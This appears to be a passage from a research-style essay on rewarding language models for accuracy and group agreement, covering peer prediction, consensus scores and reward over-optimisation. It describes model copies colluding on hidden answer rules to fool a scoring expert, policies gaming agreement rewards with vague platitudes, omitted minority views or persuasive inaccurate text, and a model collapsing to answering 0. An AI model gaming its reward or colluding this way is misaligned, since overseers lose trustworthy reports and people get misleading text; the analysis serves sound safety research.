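In that experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and the training didn't use their correct answers. The researchers first damaged a model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, treating the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.

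This restored most of the model's lost accuracy. It also worked better than using a language-model judge's preferences, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. A persuasive lie can mislead a weak judge, whereas peer prediction only requires a weak expert to detect that one answer makes another more predictable. In separate tests of how well scores identified honest models, judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100 times.

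Qiu and colleagues see the training result as evidence that the score withstands optimisation. But the test was fairly easy, because they scored a fixed set of answers in advance. The model could not try new answers and learn which ones raised its score, as Qwen2.5-3B did when it settled on 0. The training also had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The result therefore shows that peer prediction can repair a model trained to deceive, but not that it can make an ordinary model more accurate.

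The theorems cover participants who deceive on their own, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs more research. Suppose the participants agree to pick one of ten answers based on an obscure feature of the question's wording. An expert who doesn't know the rule gives each answer a probability of 0.1. If seeing the source's answer raises the probability of the agreed answer to 1, the source earns ln 10, or about 2.3, which is about five times the reward for the honest answer in the earlier example. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it considers only dishonest answers that are transformations of the participant's honest one. A well-trained expert might learn the rule and stop rewarding it, but the participants could then switch to another.

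Copies of one model could arrive at such a rule without communicating. Their shared mistakes can also earn rewards. If the expert assigns a low probability to a mistaken answer until it is shown one copy giving that answer, that copy earns a high score because its answer helps predict the others. Honest reporting, which the theorem is meant to encourage, would not prevent this because the copies would believe the mistaken answer.

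### Questions without one right answer

None of these training experiments used questions on which informed people disagree. Qiu and colleagues' question set includes philosophy and law, but each question has an answer that a program can mark. The reasons these methods work depend in different ways on questions having such answers.

When majority voting is used on a maths problem, wrong answers can differ from each other while correct ones coincide. A contested question may have only two or three common positions, and the less common ones needn't be mistakes. If a model supports a policy in 60% of its samples and opposes it in the rest, each supporting sample gets an advantage of 0.82 and each opposing one gets −1.22. Training would then teach the model to support the policy, though no one has shown that this position is right or more widely accepted.

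Averaging over a batch probably wouldn't help. A model that leans to one political side on taxes may well lean the same way on housing and immigration, and these leanings would add up like the errors from the length rule. This is an inference from the maths results. Measuring whether the updates for different political questions share a direction would test it with fairly little effort.

Proof checking doesn't apply to disputes over values, though it could help with factual claims within them, such as whether a tax plan's figures add up. Coherent reasoning is desirable on any subject, but two people with different values can reason equally well and reach opposite conclusions.

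Peer prediction can fail to reward honesty on contested questions, even though it doesn't require the participants to agree. Suppose everyone knows that 60% of the population holds one view, and each participant is a random member of that population. The expert then gives that view a probability of 0.6 both before and after it sees someone else's answer, so every answer scores 0 and honesty does no better than picking at random. Scores can differ from 0 only if the expert is unsure how opinion divides or if the participants' views are related. The assumption of a shared prior is also hardest to defend on contested questions, since people who disagree about a policy often disagree about what others think of it too.

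## How a model can raise the score without real agreement

On questions with no answer key, an agreement score has to come from people's approval or from predictions of it. That approval is real agreement only if people understand the statement in the same way and stand by it on reflection, and if the statement rules something out. Their reasons can differ. An employer might accept a $15 minimum wage because it reduces staff turnover, and a union member because it helps with rent.

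### A platitude that beats both statements

In the earlier example, group X strongly approved of statement A and group Y disliked it, while both groups moderately approved of statement B. We can add a third statement, C, "The minimum wage should be fair", which everyone in both groups approves at 0.70.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the ten people | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
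| Product of the two groups' approvals | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Bridging score, before penalties | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.200 |

C wins under every rule. Both groups approve of C more than B, so any rule that rewards approval will rank C above B. The developer needs some information besides approval to detect that C has almost no content.

A policy could therefore raise its score by writing platitudes, and it has at least four other ways to do so. The table shows how much evidence there is for each.

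| Way of raising the score | Where researchers have seen it | Seen in training on an agreement score? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | People writing for simulated raters | No |
| Leaving out minority views | Summaries by general-purpose models | No |
| Persuasive but inaccurate text | Only predicted | No |
| Uniform style | Ordinary preference tuning | No |
| Exploiting errors in simulated raters | Training with four models as raters | Yes |

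### Vague wording

In the closest test of vagueness, people took the role of the model being trained. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 US students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. GPT-4.1 read interviews with 90 people and predicted how strongly each would support a draft. The students could revise their drafts repeatedly, and those whose policies won the most support received a $50 bonus. Some students could also hear why each interviewee held their views, while the control group saw only how support was distributed.

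Both groups raised average predicted support from about 50% to 70–75%. The control group's statements scored lower for quality (0.35 against 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. One control participant described adding words to "mask the meaning of the statement itself". A student in the other group concluded that saying less seemed to work better.

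The experiment shows that weaker statements can win just as much predicted support, but it is less clear that vagueness was the reason. The two groups' statements were about equally specific (1.57 and 1.68 out of 3) and differed mainly in how often they acknowledged opposing views. The evidence that people were vague on purpose comes from interviews with 12 of the students.

One remedy is to score content separately from approval. Ravi and colleagues used this formula:

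Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

V is 1 for a valid statement and 0 for an irrelevant or adversarial one. S measures specificity, from 0 for no clear stance to 3 for several connected details. J scores the justification from 0 to 2, and P is 1 if the statement acknowledges other perspectives. Statement C would have a Q of 0. Suppose B proposes $15 over three years, with more time for small firms because their costs would rise most. It might get S = 3, J = 1 and P = 1, for a Q of 0.83. C leads B by 0.10 under the product rule, so adding Q to the reward with a weight above 0.12 would put B ahead.

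The policy could then learn to exploit the quality score. For example, a statement such as "Between $10 and $25, depending on region and firm size" contains several details but rules out very little. Claude Opus 4.6 applied the rubric in the study and closely matched human coders, but the comparison covered only 12 statements, which the coders had already used to refine the instructions.

Developers can also ask for clear statements in the prompt. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to take a single clear stance in great detail, and its system rejects very short statements. A minimum length wouldn't have stopped the student who hid the meaning by adding words. If vaguer text earned more reward, training could also gradually weaken the prompt's effect.

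*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses a simpler check as a baseline for its own measure. A language model rates a group statement from 1, for a definite stance with concrete details, to 7, for almost no clear position. The middle of the scale is for statements that balance several views and leave the overall stance unclear. The model could wrongly give a middle rating to any compromise, even one that would score well under Ravi and colleagues' rubric for acknowledging the other side. A developer who uses this check should therefore test it on detailed compromises as well as on platitudes.

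### Leaving out minority views

A statement can also avoid objections by leaving out whatever people disagree about. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on US tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Language models then summarised the opinions. A judge model trained on people's ratings of such summaries scored how well each summary represented each opinion.

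Every model represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, random groups of opinions differed by 0.001–0.002.

The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one from a person who used AI to help brew kombucha. Most models also represented these opinions less well, with average gaps of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. The two minorities shared less than 10% of their members, so a developer who checks only for people who feel outnumbered would miss most of those with unusual arguments.

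The judge model's scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, so some of the gap may come from the judge. The best general-purpose model's correlation was about 0.20. Nobody had trained the summarisers on an agreement score, so the study shows that models already tend to omit minority views but doesn't show that a reward for agreement makes them do it more.

A policy may be able to raise mean agreement by leaving out a minority view. In Bakker and colleagues' experiment, leaving out people's opinions lowered their agreement by 0.47 points. If 50 people in 1,000 hold a minority view and react in the same way, leaving it out lowers the mean by about 0.024 points. The policy gains by omitting the view if including it would lower the agreement of each of the other 950 people by more than 0.025 points. Using the lowest group's score instead of the mean would protect the 50 people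 better, but only if someone had identified them as a group.

Language models aren't yet reliable at checking which views a statement covers, which would be the obvious remedy. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arguments about 100 controversial topics. The models overestimated how many distinct viewpoints a text contained and misread concessions. In one text from the dataset, the writer concedes that Marvel may be better at team stories before arguing that DC has better characters. A checker might misread that concession as support for Marvel. A policy could then pass the check by mentioning minority views only to dismiss them. It is safer to ask people who hold a view whether the statement represents it, and to report their answers separately from the average.

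### Persuasive but inaccurate text

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to win high ratings on Community Notes might learn to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but are wrong. As models become better at research, they could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction with an agreement score. The risk depends on how often raters mistake a polished note for an accurate one.

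A developer could make any reward conditional on accuracy. Suppose an inaccurate note would score 0.6 and an accurate one 0.4. If a checker deducts 0.1 for an error, the inaccurate note still scores higher. If the checker cancels the whole reward, the inaccurate note's average reward is 0.6 times the checker's miss rate, which exceeds 0.4 only if the checker misses more than two-thirds of errors. Even a mediocre checker would help at first. But training would favour errors the checker misses, so its miss rate on the policy's notes would rise. People would still need to check a sample of notes and update the checker based on what they found.

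Li and colleagues also suggest helping raters by having one AI system attack a note's sources and logic and another defend them. The rater would then decide which was right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these systems could make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the note.

### Uniform style

Li and colleagues predict bland notes, which could also crowd out more expressive human writing. Nie and colleagues cite studies of a similar effect from ordinary preference tuning, in which RLHF made models' outputs less varied and made text that people wrote with AI help more alike. It is unknown whether agreement scores have a stronger effect.

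If every note has the same mild tone, high ratings don't show whether people accept the content or just like the tone. They also don't show whether people would have preferred a blunter note.

Li and colleagues suggest rewarding two kinds of novelty, new lines of research and new styles. New lines of research seem more useful, since a policy could reword statement C in many ways without adding anything. A developer could compare notes' claims and sources instead of their wording, and give the novelty bonus only to notes that are accurate and well rated. Without that condition, the policy might get the bonus by writing something odd.

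### Errors in simulated raters

A policy can also score well because of mistakes in the models that predict approval. In the student experiment, Ravi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 predicted the interviewees' votes on the two starting proposals with 82% accuracy. Votes on the students' revised policies might have been much harder to predict, particularly after dozens of attempts to raise the score. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and complained that the model responded as if it weren't there.

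*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to a direct demonstration. Four models evaluated each solution that a policy wrote: the policy itself and frozen models from three other developers. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to answering "Yes", which amounts to a product rule with four simulated raters.

The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but the policy still learned to exploit it. It seems to have found strategies that worked on several evaluators at once, like the policies that exploited errors shared by a whole reward-model ensemble. The judgements came from models other than the policy, unlike in the majority-vote experiment where a model learned to answer 0 to everything. But the experiment had no human raters, so it shows only that approval from several models can be misleading.

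Fresh human ratings can correct such errors if people rate the right outputs. Disagreement among simulated raters may not be a good way to choose those outputs. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by an ensemble's uncertainty worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, partly because all its members came from the same language model. Developers should therefore have people rate a random sample as well as the outputs with the highest predicted scores.

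### What over-optimisation experiments measured

How soon a policy starts to exploit a score depends on how far training moves it from the original model. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the rise and fall of the true score as they optimised outputs against a smaller reward model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the true score was:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
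reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly errors in the smaller model reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model and its training data. With best-of-n selection, the gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at a KL of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 samples, and falls to zero at a KL of 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

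They also worked out that if the smaller model's scores were the true ones plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would rise more slowly than the measured one but never fall. If noise made up half the variance, the true score would rise half a point for each extra point on the measured score. Because the true scores did fall, the errors must have been more harmful than simple noise. Likewise, random errors in a simulated rater's predicted approval would mostly waste effort, but a consistent tendency to overrate platitudes could make the policy worse as training continued.

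In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty stopped training earlier but didn't improve the true score at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result could depend on their settings.

Later work has extended the result. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL limit that grows with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore raises the limit by only 0.69. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern of over-optimisation across training methods and model sizes. It also describes reward models that reason before scoring an answer. These beat simpler models on validation tests, but their advantage shrank during policy training and often reversed. Developers therefore can't assume that the simulated rater with the best test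 accuracy will be the safest to train against.

In the simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining the reward model on fresh labels reduced over-optimisation with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve. The labels came from a reward model, so human ratings might not produce the same pattern.

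No published study appears to have measured this curve for agreement among people, though Coste and colleagues measured it for agreement among the reward models in their ensembles. Bakker and colleagues paid roughly £3 for a group of five to rate one statement. At that rate, ratings for 200 statements at each of eight stages of training would cost only about £4,800. Deciding what to measure is harder, because statement C would still look like a success if people simply rated their approval.

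### Testing whether people really agree

One option is to ask people, after they rate a statement, what it implies in concrete cases. For example, a researcher could list minimum wages of $9, $12, $15, $18 and $21 and ask which are consistent with the statement. Suppose group X thinks only $18 or more is fair, and group Y only $12 or less. For statement C, the groups would agree only that $15 doesn't fit, matching on one case out of five. If B specifies $15, they should match on all five. Multiplying these shares by the product scores gives 0.10 for C and 0.39 for B, which reverses their order.

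The researcher should ask people what the statement allows, not what they would like it to allow, because people who want different wages can still agree that B means $15. It would also be better to write the cases after the policy has written its statement, and to keep the results out of the reward. Otherwise the policy could learn to answer the expected questions clearly and stay vague about everything else.

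Asking participants to rate the statement again later would show whether their approval lasts. Some people will change their answers at random, as in the earlier study of repeated comparisons, so the researcher should compare the drop in approval with the drop for other statements. Giving half the participants the strongest objections before the second rating would also show how much of the approval depends on not having heard them. Ravi and colleagues measured results in a single session and say they don't know whether the gains would last.

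Researchers can also compare approval with what people do. The charity experiment in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* had $7,200 in real donations at stake. In groups of three, each participant proposed a split before and after a five-minute discussion. The consensus score was Krippendorff's alpha for the three splits, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, even though the facilitator didn't significantly increase the consensus score.

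The facilitators changed how people split the money. One that followed a set of principles for good discussion lowered the average share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, and one that summarised the discussion lowered it by 3.8 points. The analysis was exploratory, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p < 0.001). In the transcripts, the facilitators appear to draw attention to unusual proposals by repeating them. The consensus score doesn't reflect such a shift, because it measures only how closely people's splits match. Three people score 100 whether they all choose 40–30–30 or all choose 20–40–40.

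Participants' impressions of the process were also unreliable. Many praised the facilitators for including everyone, but turns were no more evenly spread than in groups without a facilitator. If a developer had used such impressions as a reward, the facilitators would have scored higher without making participation more equal.

The study rewarded people for agreeing, which weakens it as a test of genuine agreement. The researchers told participants that groups with greater consensus would have more influence over the real donations, so someone might have moved closer to the others' splits to give the group more influence, without changing their mind. Agreement was also high without facilitators, which left them little room to increase it. A stronger test would be to give each person a separate sum to divide a few weeks later, with no reward for agreeing, and check whether they still followed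 the group's split.

### Does rewarding agreement punish correct dissent?

Even a perfect test of genuine agreement wouldn't show that people were right. The corrections about the Los Angeles mayoral election were true but never reached consensus, and a policy trained on such ratings could learn to avoid similar corrections. It could also become worse at helping people develop unpopular ideas, some of which will turn out to be right.

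The usual reply is that agreement should be rewarded only in text that people are meant to share, such as public notes and group statements. Li and colleagues make a related distinction between personal AI systems, which they expect to tailor information to each user, and Community Notes, which they see as a way to preserve a common body of information. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best case for abolishing the minimum wage needs a strong argument, whether or not trade unionists would approve of it.

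This answers the objection for private conversations, as long as training on shared text doesn't change how the model behaves in them. It might, because the model uses the same weights for both. A developer could train a separate policy for shared text, or test whether the model gets worse at helping with unpopular arguments after training.

The objection still applies to shared text. An accuracy check can block a popular falsehood, but it doesn't raise the reward for an unpopular truth. Training with GRPO may help because it compares outputs only within a prompt, so the advantages don't change if one side marks down every correction of a false claim by 0.1. But a draft that avoids the claim escapes the penalty and gains an advantage over the rest. The developer would therefore have to withhold the reward from drafts that don't address the claim, and use agreement only to choose among accurate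 drafts that do.

A shared statement can also describe a disagreement instead of hiding it. It might report that both groups want a higher minimum wage, that X wants $18 and Y wants $12, and that they disagree about how many jobs the higher figure would eliminate. Both groups could accept this as accurate without giving up their positions, and it has far more content than statement C. But a legislature would still have to choose a figure that one group opposes.
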